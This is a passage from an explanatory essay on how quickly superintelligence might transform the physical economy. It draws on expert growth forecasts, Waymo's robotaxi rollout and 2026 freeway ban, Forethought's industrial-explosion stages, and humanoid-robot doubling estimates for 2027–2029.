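A superintelligence could presumably do the other two-thirds as well, so today's gains may be a poor guide to its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In every group, the median respondent expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical medium-run forecasts of 2.0%.

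The researchers then asked about a rapid scenario for 2030, similar to LEAP's, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Even so, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and experts as a whole expected about 4%. At 4%, an economy doubles in about 18 years, compared with 28 at 2.5%. The experts also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

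These forecasts imply that the technology would spread slowly even after it worked. Respondents cited adoption delays, ageing populations, government policy, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. But no earlier technology could do most human work, and respondents were much less sure of their answers for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the economy's future mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle the question.

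### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best available comparison for household robots, because they must also handle a messy physical world. In 1987, Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2007, a race run by the US military's research agency made driverless cars seem practical to many people. Brooks rode in one of Google's test cars, which preceded Waymo's, in 2012. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the general public in 2024.

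Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is about one ride a week for every 260 American households. The company reported 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, a fivefold increase in 11 months. The number then took roughly another year to double.

Safety does not explain the slow spread of driverless cars. Fortune reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers far more use than any household robot has had.

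Despite Waymo's good average, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure near San Francisco and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

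Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was its second freeway halt in California in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

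Waymo's service also still needs people. Brooks lists customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. He expects Waymo to reach about ten major cities in 2026 and doubts it can reach 50 before 2028.

The comparison with self-driving cars may be too pessimistic for robots. A slow machine in a kitchen can do less harm than a car on a freeway, and it wouldn't need a permit from each city. Most of the 37 years also went into making the cars work, and a superintelligence could shorten that stage the most. In other ways, self-driving cars were easier to develop. Waymo could buy finished vehicles from carmakers and add its own equipment, while most of the factories for capable humanoids do not exist yet. Roads also have standard signs and lanes, unlike kitchens.

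### The industrial explosion

People who expect faster change argue that a superintelligence would remove many of these delays itself. It could design better robots and the factories to build them, then use the robots to build more factories. The research organization Forethought calls this an industrial explosion, and *The industrial explosion* (2025) divides it into three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** People do the physical work while AI plans it and tells them what to do. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
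2. **Robots build robots.** Machines replace the human workers and make more machines and factories. Forethought estimates that with current physical technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. **Tiny machines build almost anything.** They assemble products with atomic precision, and the doubling time could fall to weeks or even days.

Robots that copy themselves would grow exponentially:

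robots after t months = starting number × 2^(t/d)

If the number of robots doubles every year, a million become 32 million in five years, but if it doubles every month, that growth takes only five months.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue that the case for this kind of feedback is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that software research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, while a second robot factory needs no new ideas, only land, materials, energy and more robots. Natural resources would eventually limit the growth, though not by 2029.

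Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI could improve extremely fast once it automates AI research, but objects that hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build. Some forecasters point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. This proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but Epoch AI considers it weak evidence about machines because nobody knows whether the comparison holds.

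Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do and how many copies exist, and then estimating how long they would need. The only public example it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that could double in weeks. But Binder assumes an economy with abundant robot labour, so his example doesn't show whether the world could have that labour by 2029.

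Epoch AI defends this kind of analysis by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space. He was right, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. A superintelligence could shorten a delay like this by doing the engineering faster, but it would still have to build and test the hardware.

### If superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2028

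Reaching enough users need not be an obstacle for software. A tenth of American adults is about 27 million people, and the leading companies could offer a superintelligence through apps that far more people already use. OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 shows that a new model can reach an app's existing users within days.

Price and the maker's willingness to release the technology matter more. If an hour's use cost $100 at first (an invented figure) and the cost fell fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would be $25 after one year and about $6 after two. Someone who used it for an hour a week would pay about $108 a month after one year or $27 after two, and only the lower price is close to today's ordinary subscriptions. Short questions would cost much less than an hour's work. A company might also offer some use at a loss, or keep its chips for its own research and sell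 very little.

Robots take longer because someone has to make each one. At recent growth rates, the world will have roughly 200,000 humanoids at the end of 2027 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. The table applies Forethought's one-year doubling time to those numbers and shows how fast they would have to double to supply one in ten American homes.

| | Superintelligence at the end of 2027 | Superintelligence at the end of 2028 |
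|---|---|---|
| Time left before 2030 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Cost of an hour's use by the deadline, if it starts at $100 | About $6 | $25 |
| Humanoids in the world at the start | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Humanoids by the deadline, doubling yearly | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Doubling time needed for 13 million | 4 months | 2.5 months |

A one-year doubling time would at first be slower than current growth, since human workers are already roughly tripling robot production each year from a very small base. Robots that build robots would matter more in the 2030s, when they could keep production growing at a scale where ordinary manufacturers' growth usually slows.

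By 2029, a superintelligence would do more by helping people expand ordinary factories. Even without its help, Denain and Rivière's estimates for a surge in demand at the end of 2027 imply 2 to 3.5 million general-purpose robots worldwide by the end of 2029. That could be enough for one in ten American workplaces, but only if the United States got 23% to 40% of the robots, far more than its present share. Even if a superintelligence tripled the total to 6 to 10.5 million, there would still be too few robots for one in ten American homes.

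If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2028, few new factories could open before the deadline. Better software could improve the robots people already own, but many of those were built for show and have simple hands that software can't replace.

The quickest physical effects of superintelligence might come through human workers rather than robots. A superintelligence could guide a plumber or a factory worker through a difficult job using a phone camera and an earpiece, and nearly every worker already owns a phone.
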